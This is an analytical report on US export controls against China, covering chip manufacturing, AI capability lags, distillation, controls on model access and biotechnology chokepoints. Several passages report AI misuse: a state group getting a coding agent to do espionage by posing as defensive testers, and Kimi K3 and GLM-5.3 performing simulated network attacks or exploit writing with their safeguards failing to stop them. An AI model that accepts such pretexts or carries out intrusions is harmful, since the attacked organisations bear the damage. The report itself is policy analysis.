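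A Chinese EUV machine is further off. Engineers in Shenzhen, reportedly including former ASML staff, finished a prototype in early 2025, partly by taking apart older ASML machines. It could produce EUV light but had not yet made working chips, according to Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The official target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began using its machines for mass production only around 2019. A team that copies a working design can avoid many dead ends, but it still needs mirrors as accurate as those from Germany's Zeiss, which China's best optics institute cannot yet make.

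Lithography controls are therefore most effective at denying China EUV machines. They do much less to limit its use of the immersion machines it already owns, which is why AEI wants to stop ASML from servicing them.

### Memory

Chinese industry is weakest in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CXMT, China's largest maker of conventional memory, is the fourth-largest in the world. It raised 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion) when it listed its shares in July 2026, according to The Tribune's *Chinas CXMT starts small-scale HBM3E production to supply domestic AI chipmakers*. But HBM is made of stacked layers, and one bad layer can spoil a whole stack. If each of eight layers had an 85 per cent chance of being sound, only 27 per cent of the stacks would work.

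Sources in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* say that only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E meets specifications, compared with about 70 per cent at South Korea's SK Hynix. At those yields, CXMT must start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many stacks as SK Hynix for each good one. Foreign rivals have sold this type of memory since 2024. CXMT had sent samples to chip designers and planned limited production by the end of the year. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

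The American ban of December 2024 on exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) seriously limits Chinese chip designers. They buy foreign HBM on the grey market, typically for several times the normal price. Huawei says its Ascend 950 series uses HBM of its own, but it has not said who makes it or where. A Chinese factory may have secretly learned to make HBM, or Huawei may be repackaging foreign memory. Until outsiders know which, they cannot tell how many chips Huawei could make if it lost all access to foreign memory.

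### Packaging and software

A packaging plant mounts the processor and memory close together and links them with thousands of tiny connections. Huawei's 910C also joins two dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. Joining them proved difficult and contributed to shortages, according to a report on SemiWiki. Packaging can use less advanced machines than fabrication does, so the controls limit it mainly by keeping Chinese designers out of TSMC's plants.

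Export controls do little at the software stage. Nvidia's advantage there is CUDA, a software platform that developers have used for nearly two decades. Huawei offers its own platform, CANN. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips before releasing it in April 2026, and Alibaba and Tencent offered it to cloud customers within hours.

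Chinese chips are still less popular for training than for inference. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) found that developers had started to train some models on them. But the business magazine Inc. Russia reported in September 2026 that leading Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, still trained on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, which would give it a strong reason to switch.

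### How much computing power China makes

Converting Chinese chips into H100-equivalents requires a performance figure for each model. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed 60 per cent as well as an H100. The peak speed Huawei gives for the newer 950PR implies a total processing performance (TPP) of about 8,000, half that of an H100. The 30 per cent figure in the table below for Cambricon, a smaller Beijing designer, is an assumption. The two Huawei figures for 2026 are alternatives and should not be added together.

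| Company and year | Chips | What the figure counts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2025 | 812,000 | Estimated shipments | At most 490,000 |
| Huawei, 2026 | 800,000 | A target of 1.6 million dies, at two per chip | 480,000 |
| Huawei, 2026 | 750,000 | Planned output of the 950PR alone | 380,000 |
| Cambricon, 2025 | 116,000 | Estimated shipments | 35,000 |
| Cambricon, 2026 | 500,000 | Planned output | 150,000 |

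Huawei's total for 2025 is a maximum because some of the chips were older and weaker than the 910C. Even that maximum is smaller than the 600,000 H200s held up in Hong Kong. Cambricon's plan, which Tom's Hardware reported from Bloomberg, may also be too ambitious. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warned that competition for SMIC's capacity could sharply limit Cambricon.

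Estimates of Huawei's chip output are not always independent. Epoch AI, for example, combines other analysts' figures, so several published estimates may come from the same source.

Prices suggest that supply is well short of demand. Chips usually get cheaper as they age, but the 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 110,000 by September, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. Huawei raised the quoted price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, before the chip was available. The article attributes these increases largely to the cost of memory.

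Die counts also suggest that memory now limits production more than SMIC's capacity does. About 76 large AI dies fit on a wafer. At a yield of 20 per cent, 15 of them work, so Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies needs about 8,900 wafers a month. That is less than half of Reuters' low figure for SMIC's capacity, just under 20,000. But phone processors and other designers' chips compete for the same wafers, so SMIC could still become the bottleneck if memory supplies improved.

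Huawei has brought forward its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The new date suggests that design is going well, but gives little indication of how many chips Huawei will be able to deliver. The article itself quotes a Chinese economist who says China still lags in advanced manufacturing.

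### A large share of a smaller market

In August 2026 TrendForce forecast that Chinese suppliers would take 90 per cent of the country's AI chip market (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*). Two months earlier it had forecast that they would take 79 per cent of AI servers (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). Neither figure by itself shows that China has nearly replaced the chips it is denied.

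A country can raise the domestic share of its chip market by importing less. In 2025 Chinese companies supplied 1.64 million of the 4 million AI chips sold in China, or 41 per cent. TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese chips to grow by about 83 per cent in 2026. If shipments of all Chinese AI chips grew at that rate, Chinese companies would supply 3 million. If those made up 90 per cent of the market, total sales in China would be 3.3 million, a sixth fewer than in 2025.

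China's total computing power might still rise. Many of the missing imports were probably H20s, which have less than a sixth of an H100's TPP, so by that measure one 950PR would more than replace an H20. But we cannot tell from the 90 per cent domestic share whether the total rose or fell. If Beijing let in the H200s from Hong Kong, for example, the domestic share would fall even though China would have more computing power.

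In a June 2026 survey of 60 Chinese technology executives, firms were spending 30 per cent of their AI chip budgets on local chips and planned to raise this to 46 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. These shares differ from those based on sales inside China, possibly because the survey includes spending on chips abroad.

### The dies that TSMC made

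Huawei was less self-sufficient in 2025 than it appeared. It had used a shell company to obtain dies from TSMC in Taiwan, more than 2 million by Miller's count in AI Frontiers. These were enough for more processors than it shipped that year, and AEI says that most of the 2025 shipments used this stock.

Other estimates are consistent with this. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would produce only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. If he was right, about three quarters of the 812,000 chips it shipped came from stock. JP Morgan expected Huawei to get 600,000 to 650,000 large dies from Chinese factories that year, according to 3DTested. Those would make at most 325,000 two-die chips, so about 60 per cent of the shipments would have relied on TSMC dies. TSMC's share would be lower if many of the shipped chips had only one die.

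SemiAnalysis had earlier said that Huawei was getting only thousands of wafers from TSMC, compared with tens of thousands from SMIC. But Miller's figure of 2 million dies would require at least 26,000 wafers, even if every die worked. Either most of the deliveries were still unknown when SemiAnalysis wrote, or Miller's figure is too high.

Huawei's stock of foreign-made dies made Chinese manufacturing look stronger in 2025 than it was, but it could also hide rapid growth in 2026. SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out by about mid-2026. If Huawei shipped as many chips in 2026 as in 2025 but used only Chinese dies, its total would be flat even though domestic production had grown by a factor of 2.5 to 4.

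### What state money has bought

China's national chip fund started in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. Beijing added a second fund of 204 billion in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024, for a total of roughly $95 billion. Local governments and tax breaks add more. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts public funding since 2014 at about $150 billion. China aimed to make 70 per cent of the chips it used by the end of 2025 but reached only about 30 per cent.

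Some of the money was wasted or stolen. Hongxin Semiconductor (HSMC) planned to spend about 128 billion yuan on a factory in Wuhan, with backing from the local government, but collapsed without producing chips commercially. In 2022 Chinese investigators opened a corruption case against Ding Wenwu, the president of the national fund. In 2025 Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip company the fund had supported, received a suspended death sentence for corruption. There is no reliable estimate of the total loss.

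The programme also helped build successful companies. Naura, a leading maker of chipmaking equipment, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, and Chinese firms now supply 40 per cent of the domestic market for etching and thin-film deposition machines. Beijing can afford to waste a good deal of money if a few companies succeed, but the experienced engineers who spent years at the failed ones are harder to replace.

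### Would China have done better without the controls?

Whether the controls backfired depends on how strong China's chip industry would have been without them, and Miller thinks it would have been much stronger. SMIC would probably have bought many more EUV machines after the first, and Beijing would have given it more public money. He expects SMIC would have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC. Western rivals would have invested less because SMIC's expansion would have reduced their profits.

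Miller assumes that SMIC could have learned to use EUV machines well and that ASML would have kept supplying and servicing them for years. Samsung and Intel both own EUV machines but have struggled to match TSMC's yields, so SMIC was far from certain to reach second place.

CSIS's paper on localisation argues that the controls made reluctant Chinese companies buy local products, which decades of Chinese industrial policy had failed to do. Domestic suppliers held 10 to 15 per cent of China's market for chipmaking equipment before the controls tightened, and their share rose from 25 to 35 per cent between 2024 and 2025. SMIC was using 68 per cent of its factory capacity in early 2023 and almost 94 per cent in mid-2026.

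This account assumes that Chinese companies would otherwise have kept buying foreign equipment, and that progress with older chips will carry over to advanced ones. CSIS accepts that most of the equipment gains are probably in older generations. SMIC's recent growth is also only partly relevant because, according to its co-chief executive, the surge came mostly from chips other than CPUs and GPUs, the main processors in AI servers.

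CSIS's earlier paper on the equipment industry casts doubt on the assumption that the controls caused the growth. It found that research spending at eight Chinese equipment makers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though slightly more slowly after 2021. China also came to dominate solar cells without any American export controls on the equipment to make them. But the paper's data end in 2024, before the latest rise in the equipment share, and it also found strong evidence that the controls increased China's desire for independence. In 2019, before any significant controls applied to the memory maker YMTC, the company and its suppliers had more than 800 people working to remove American technology from its production. The threat of controls can therefore speed up localisation even where the controls do not apply.

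Miller and CSIS's paper on localisation also measure different things. With EUV machines, SMIC would have made a larger number of advanced chips but remained dependent on ASML. It now makes fewer of them but relies increasingly on Chinese suppliers. Export controls can therefore reduce China's computing power now while making it less vulnerable to controls later.

For the controls to backfire in terms of computing power, faster growth has to make up for the output lost at the start. Suppose that without controls China would have made k times as many advanced chips at the outset, and that output grows by a factor of g each year with controls and h without them. If g is larger than h, the time to catch up is:

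years to catch up = ln(k) / ln(g / h)

If controls cut China's chip output to a fifth of what it would have been but raised annual growth from 30 to 50 per cent, output would take about 11 years to catch up. If they raised growth to 100 per cent, it would take less than four. These growth rates are illustrative, but they show why a rising domestic share does not prove that the controls backfired.

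The table gives four figures that would help to decide between Miller's account and CSIS's account of faster localisation.

| Figure to watch | Position in late 2026 | Would support Miller | Would support CSIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large dies that Chinese factories make for Huawei each year | JP Morgan forecast 800,000 to 850,000 for 2026 | Growth slows once the TSMC stock is gone | Output doubles every year to 2028 |
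| Chinese-made HBM | No volume production | CXMT's yields stay low and chip designers still need foreign memory | 8 million good stacks a year, enough for a million chips like the 910C |
| Chinese immersion machines | A target of five a year | They print only older chips | Dozens a year go into 7 nm factories |
| Chinese share of equipment on 7 nm production lines | Unpublished; 35 per cent of the whole equipment market in 2025 | It stays far below the share for older chips | It approaches that share while yields rise |

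China's computing power over the next few years depends most on the number of dies. The equipment share matters more in the longer term, because it shows whether Chinese factories could keep growing if ASML and other foreign suppliers stopped selling and servicing their machines.

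## Whether less computing power means weaker AI

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, yet China's best models are only six and a half months behind in capability, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. These figures can both be right because developers use chips for several purposes, and a shortage affects some of these uses more than others.

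### Training, experiments and serving

A developer needs compute to train a model, serve it to users, and run experiments on how to train the next one. The final training run can be small. Kimi K3's probably took 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips.

Experiments take a lot of chips because most new ideas fail and a lab has to test many of them. A lab with half the chips can run half as many tests, or smaller ones, but a method that works in a small model does not always work in a large one.

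The total compute used to serve a model to users keeps growing for as long as people use it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data, while running the model takes about two per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Serving has therefore used as much compute as training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, that is 90 trillion tokens, which 100 million people each using 10,000 tokens a day would reach in 90 days.

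Agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use far more tokens. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at a simulated cyberattack. One of those ordinary users would take 27 years to use that many.

When computing power is short, AI companies usually cut service to users first. They can limit use overnight, as DeepSeek did in 2025, but stopping a training run halfway wastes what they have already spent on it. They probably cut experiments next and the training run for their flagship model last. A private company cannot neglect its users for long, because revenue from users funds the next model. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. A state programme does not depend on customers,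 so it can put nearly all its chips into research and training.

This order could change if agents take over much of AI research. Running models would then be part of the research, so a shortage of chips to run them would slow development of the next model.

### How far Chinese models trail

Evaluators often express a gap in months, counting back to when an American or closed model first performed as well as the best Chinese or open-weight model does now. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. AISI looked only at cyber skills. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined a June 2026 model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer cyber figure for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

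| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, overall (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open and closed models, overall (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open and closed models, cyber (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| GLM-5.2 and American models, overall (CAISI) | July 2026 | About 6 months |
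| GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Open-weight and Chinese models are different groups, but the distinction made little difference to measured capability in 2026. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), slightly above Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max Preview at 150.2.

The four-month figure is the lowest estimate of how far open models lag behind the leading model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open model then available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch AI required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds the frontier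 rises by 14 points a year, which implies a lag of about seven months (8/14 × 12).

Public tests also overstate how capable open models are, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for those tests. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81 on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. On CAISI's own unpublished programming test, they scored 42 and 78. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, its comparison could overstate the gap, because evaluators often run open models through outside hosts that may degrade their performance.

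The much-quoted 2.7 per cent performance gap between American and Chinese AI means little, because it compares scores on a scale with no natural zero. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports the figure, and Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) gives the scores behind it as 1,503 and 1,464 on the user-voting site Arena. That 39-point lead means that users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. Arena also mostly measures how much people like everyday answers, and a model can be good enough for those while being much worse at difficult work.

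### The Kimi K3 assessment

The difference was clearest in July 2026, when the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 a week after its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and awards partial credit for each step towards a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 computers. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

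| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full control of the target program (of 41) | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the network (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network (of 10) | Not given | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

The 76 per cent figure comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which also suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. A model trained on another model's answers can learn only what those answers contain, and the public versions of American models have safeguards against much exploit work.

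Several features of the tests limit what we can conclude from the scores. The evaluators switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so customers would not have got the same results. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench, because Moonshot's hosting restricted what the institutes could run. The simulated network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. Even so, Kimi K3 completed one attack from start to finish, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A model well behind the frontier may therefore be good enough for a state that wants to break into poorly defended networks.

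### Why the lag grows more slowly than the compute gap

Each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a large difference in chips translates into a modest difference in time. If two countries use equally efficient methods, the lag is roughly:

lag in months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(G)

R is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. G is the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year, counting better methods as well as more chips. Heffernan reports an Institute for Progress estimate that a 16-fold advantage (R = 16) would put China about 13 months behind if it could not distil American models. That implies a G of about 13. Doubling the advantage to 32-fold would lengthen the lag by only a little over three months.

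Following American labs closely reduces China's lag further. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not do this. ChinaTalk draws on the Institute for Progress's work, so the agreement between their estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if the two were produced independently.

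ChinaTalk calls the follower's advantage "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another rider's slipstream. Chinese researchers can read about promising techniques, copy efficiency gains that American labs have already proved, and buy similar specialised training data more cheaply, and spies can steal unpublished work. The follower also avoids paying for the leader's failed experiments.

The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability can fall quickly, according to Epoch AI's figures. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) after about 6.6 × 10^25 training operations. Less than six months later, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with 5.8 × 10^24, under a tenth as many. Epoch labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative, but even if the true figure were half that, Kimi K2.5 would have used less than a fifth as many operations as GPT-5.

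Distillation probably accounts for much of what China gains by following. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to reproduce them. If a lab's own model solves a hard mathematics problem once in 100 attempts, the lab needs about 100 attempts to get one correct solution to train on. With a stronger model that solves the problem half the time, it needs about two. The lab saves most of the compute it would have used to search for solutions, and much of the human effort of writing examples.

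American developers can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts or by showing only a model's answer and not its reasoning. They also accuse rivals of evading these defences. Moonshot has been accused of distilling American models, an accusation that China's embassy called entirely unfounded, according to Heffernan. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) expects that the lag could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. That would add only two or three months and keep the lag within the range Epoch has recorded since 2023.

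Distillation also weakens the argument that domestic safety rules would give China the lead, as their opponents fear. If American companies held each model for six extra months of safety tests, Chinese labs would have nothing new to copy during that time. ChinaTalk concludes that the balance between the best models might not change much. The delay could still give China the lead if Chinese spies stole the models during testing.

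But as ChinaTalk points out, even a distilled or stolen model takes computing power to deploy at scale, so a Chinese lab could have a model as good as an American one and still lack the chips to serve as many people.

### One project's share of the chips

A state can respond to a shortage of computing power by choosing who gets it. ChinaTalk's figures imply that China has about 3.6 million H100-equivalents usable for frontier training, a third of them rented. A state project that received 200,000 would take less than 6 per cent of the total.

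Those 200,000 chips could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed. That is about a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 and slightly more than its speculative figure for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The project could use the chips for experiments during the rest of the year.

Removing the rented chips would hardly affect such a project. China would have 2.4 million H100-equivalents left, and the project's share would rise to about 8 per cent. Everyone else's supply would fall by more than a third, from 3.4 million to 2.2 million. Controls can therefore make AI services slower and more expensive across an economy while still leaving one favoured programme with all the chips it needs. Controls would have to remove almost nine tenths of China's frontier-usable compute before the project took up even half of what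 remained.

Beijing would have difficulty bringing the chips together. They belong to rival companies, are spread across many buildings and come from several makers, and engineers cannot easily combine Huawei and Nvidia chips in one efficient training run. The rented chips are abroad, so a secret project would avoid them. Still, DeepSeek alone plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, so a single site of roughly this size is feasible, although each of those chips may be weaker than an H100.

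Supporters of export controls can reply that the frontier does not stand still. Woodward and Rogoyski put the growth in the cost of leading models at a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. If the project's needs grow faster than the country's supply, its share rises:

share after t years = 5.6% × (f / g)^t

Here f is the yearly growth in what the project needs and g is the growth in the national total. The growth rates in this table are illustrative.

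| Years from now | Needs triple, supply doubles | Needs grow 3.5-fold, supply 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 13% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 30% |
| 3 | 19% | 71% |

In the second case, the project would need the whole national supply in about three and a half years. Controls on chipmaking machines matter most here because they slow the growth of supply. The reply also applies only to a state that wants to stay near the frontier. Matching last year's best model takes less computing power every year, so a government satisfied with that would need a shrinking share of the national supply.

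The favoured project would also suffer indirectly, because it relies on methods and engineers from companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba. If these companies run fewer experiments, they will have fewer discoveries to pass on. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be.

### Controlling models directly

If a rival can get near the frontier by copying American models, Washington could try to control the models as well as the chips. It first did so in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the rule created a new export code, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Eighteen close allies received preferential access, while countries under an arms embargo had almost no access. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

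The threshold might have missed important models. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model in August 2025, took fewer than 10^26 operations. The rule also concerned copies of the weights, so it did not address foreign customers using a model over the internet.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one named firm without a published rule. The letter covered any transfer of the Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person. Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and the company's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. International access to Fable returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

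According to legal commentary that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the directive was the first time a government had enforced export controls against access to a running AI model. A remote user receives the model's answers while the software stays on the company's servers, and American officials had not generally treated such use as an export. The directive came without published criteria, so other developers could not tell which capabilities would bring them a similar letter.

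Firms that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Other leading American developers have reportedly agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. An executive order the same month created a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release. These measures give Washington lasting influence over who uses American AI, but they give allies a reason to look for other suppliers.

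Access controls can deny a rival state the use of a valuable AI model. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The group gained use of the agent by pretending to carry out defensive security tests. Limiting the strongest models to known customers would make that trick harder, though a state could still steal an approved customer's account. Such a limit also helps only until an open-weight model can do the same work, which would take about four to seven months, judging by recent lags.

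### Why open weights escape

Access controls depend on a company being able to refuse a customer or switch off a server. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up both powers. AISI notes that anyone can copy, modify and redistribute the files, and that the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model. Users can also remove its safeguards. The January 2025 rule excluded open-weight models, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models has so far not covered them either.

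An American licence requirement would do little about Kimi K3, because Moonshot, a Beijing company, made it. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Chinese government could stop such releases more easily than the American government could. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that if that happened, countries using Chinese models as insurance against American restrictions would lose access to future versions. China's state laboratories would presumably keep their access.

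Open models can be dangerous even when they are months behind the frontier. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

Chip controls still affect how widely a state can use a model that it downloads for free. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Running a single copy therefore requires the memory of at least 20 H200 chips (141 gigabytes each). Any large state can find 20 chips for an intelligence agency, but running ten thousand copies, enough to give agents to a whole army or civil service, would take at least 200,000 chips.

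## Whether biotechnology has anything comparable to cut off

Running AI on a large scale requires advanced chips, which few companies can supply. A state expanding its biotechnology needs many different inputs, most of which it can buy from several countries or make at home. Western companies hold large shares of many biotechnology markets, but few of their products are chokepoints, meaning products with few suppliers and no good substitute.

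*A Competitive Analysis of the Biomanufacturing Strategic Landscape and Technology Stack* (Fluegel, 2026) compares China with the United States and its partners at each stage of biomanufacturing, the use of living cells or their parts to make products. Fluegel finds that the United States and its partners are ahead at most stages but that their lead is shrinking. Much of his evidence is market data about medicines. He warns that such data are a poor guide to strength because Chinese firms often pursue volume or control of a supply chain instead of profit.

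### Research tools

Illumina, an American company, once dominated the market for standard DNA sequencers, which read DNA in short pieces. China's BGI Group, with heavy state support, now makes machines that do the same job. Western firms still lead in newer machines that read longer pieces, but Fluegel judges that both sides have all the sequencing they need. DNA synthesis, which writes DNA instead of reading it, has followed a similar path, with Chinese firms such as GenScript quickly gaining market share.

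China banned imports of Illumina's sequencers for eight months and lifted the ban in November 2025, according to the blog post *China's Thaw on Illumina Masks Deeper Biotech Rivalry* (2025). A government is unlikely to ban machines its laboratories need, so the ban is some evidence that China can do without Illumina, although its laboratories could presumably keep using the sequencers they already had.

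Analytical instruments come closer to a chokepoint. Three American companies, Thermo Fisher, Agilent and Waters, dominate the market for mass spectrometers, which identify molecules by their mass. But laboratories use them mainly in early research, so a ban would take a long time to affect production, which would give China time to find other suppliers.

American, European and Japanese firms sell more than 65 per cent of the enzymes that biologists use to manipulate DNA. China still imports most of its research supplies, especially the best grades, but Chinese manufacturers make working substitutes. Fluegel therefore sees little leverage in cutting off these supplies.

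Biological data mostly flow towards China. Western genetic databases are largely open to researchers everywhere, while China restricts foreign access to its own and requires biotechnology firms to share genetic data with the government. Closing the Western databases now would not remove the copies Chinese researchers already have. Fluegel thinks neither side is short of genetic data today, but that this could change if AI becomes the usual way to design biological parts.

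AI models for biology are even harder to withhold, because developers have published the weights of many leading ones. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences that the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, took about 2 × 10^24 operations to train. A thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed could do that in about two months. Even the AI Diffusion Rule would not have covered Evo 2, because its weights are public and its training compute was far below the rule's threshold.

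### Making medicines

Western suppliers have more leverage over the production of medicines. By one estimate, four American and German firms hold 80 per cent of the market for pharmaceutical-grade bioreactors, the vessels in which drugmakers grow cells. An export ban would mainly slow the building of new plants. It would affect plants that use disposable bioreactors sooner, because they need a steady supply of plastic bags that often fit only one manufacturer's system. Fluegel judges China to be at least level with the West in the large, simple bioreactors that make bulk products such as animal-feed additives.

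The best candidate for a chokepoint is affinity resin, a material that captures one target molecule from a crude mixture. Makers of antibody drugs need it every day. Western firms dominate the market, and Chinese competitors supply only part of China's demand. Fluegel considers these resins one of the strongest sources of short-term leverage for the United States and its partners.

The resins are hard to replace partly because a drugmaker that changes its manufacturing process has to satisfy the regulator again. Beijing writes the rules for medicines sold in China, however, and could speed up these approvals in an emergency. The length of a shortage is roughly:

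shortage = time to produce and approve a substitute − time that stocks last

As an illustration, if switching to a substitute took 24 months and stocks lasted nine, drugmakers would go short for 15 months. If Beijing sped up approval and cut the switch to 12 months, the shortage would last three. Faster approval would not help if no Chinese resin were good enough. Beijing also could not speed up approval in Europe or the United States, so Chinese drugmakers might lose exports for longer.

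| Input | Main suppliers | Substitutes | Who depends on whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencers | Illumina, BGI; two Western firms lead in long-read machines | Good for most work | Neither side much |
| DNA synthesis | Western firms, GenScript | Good | Neither side much |
| Mass spectrometers | Three American firms dominate | Limited Chinese production | China, but a ban would act slowly |
| Enzymes and other reagents | American, European and Japanese firms | Chinese products work but are weaker at the high end | China, slightly |
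| Biological data | Open Western databases, closed Chinese ones | Each side has its own | China gains more from the exchange |
| AI models for biology | Many developers | Published models | Neither side much |
| Pharmaceutical-grade bioreactors | Four firms with about 80 per cent | Chinese firms mostly serve their home market | China, for new plants |
| Affinity resins | A few Western firms | Limited | China |
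| Contract research and manufacturing | WuXi AppTec, WuXi Biologics, Western and other Asian firms | Exist, but have little spare capacity | United States |
| Vitamins and amino acids | Almost entirely Chinese firms | Few | United States |

Western countries hold a smaller share of the biotechnology market than the United States holds of the AI chip market, and their share is spread over more firms and countries. A ban on resins or bioreactors would need at least German agreement, just as a ban on lithography machines needs Dutch agreement.

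### The controls that do limit exports

The Australia Group's lists are the oldest of these controls. Once the Group's members agree on a change, writing it into national law can take months or more than a year. In May 2021 they agreed to control software that lets a DNA synthesiser build working genetic parts from digital sequences, and the United States adopted the change that October, according to Visual Compliance's *Commerce Control List Expansion of Controls on Certain Biological Equipment Software* (2021). In November 2021 they agreed to change the controls on safety cabinets and other containment equipment, but the United States did not publish its rule until January 2023, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions from 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023).

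The lists are meant to keep weapons programmes from buying what they need, not to slow a rival's biotechnology industry. The American controls of January 2025 resemble the chip rules more closely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025) requires licences for two kinds of instrument. One is the advanced flow cytometer, which measures many features of individual cells. The rule covers models with at least 26 detectors or channels, and any designed for spectral analysis, which records a wide range of the light each cell gives off. The other is a type of mass spectrometer designed to study whole proteins. The rule also covers the technology for making either instrument, but exempts devices authorised for medical use in the United States and requires no licence for sales to a group of mostly allied countries.

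The Bureau's main concern is that a rival state could use the large, detailed datasets these instruments produce to train AI for military purposes, such as improving soldiers' performance or possibly designing biological weapons. The Bureau is therefore trying to slow AI for biology by limiting the supply of new measurements, since it cannot recall models already published.

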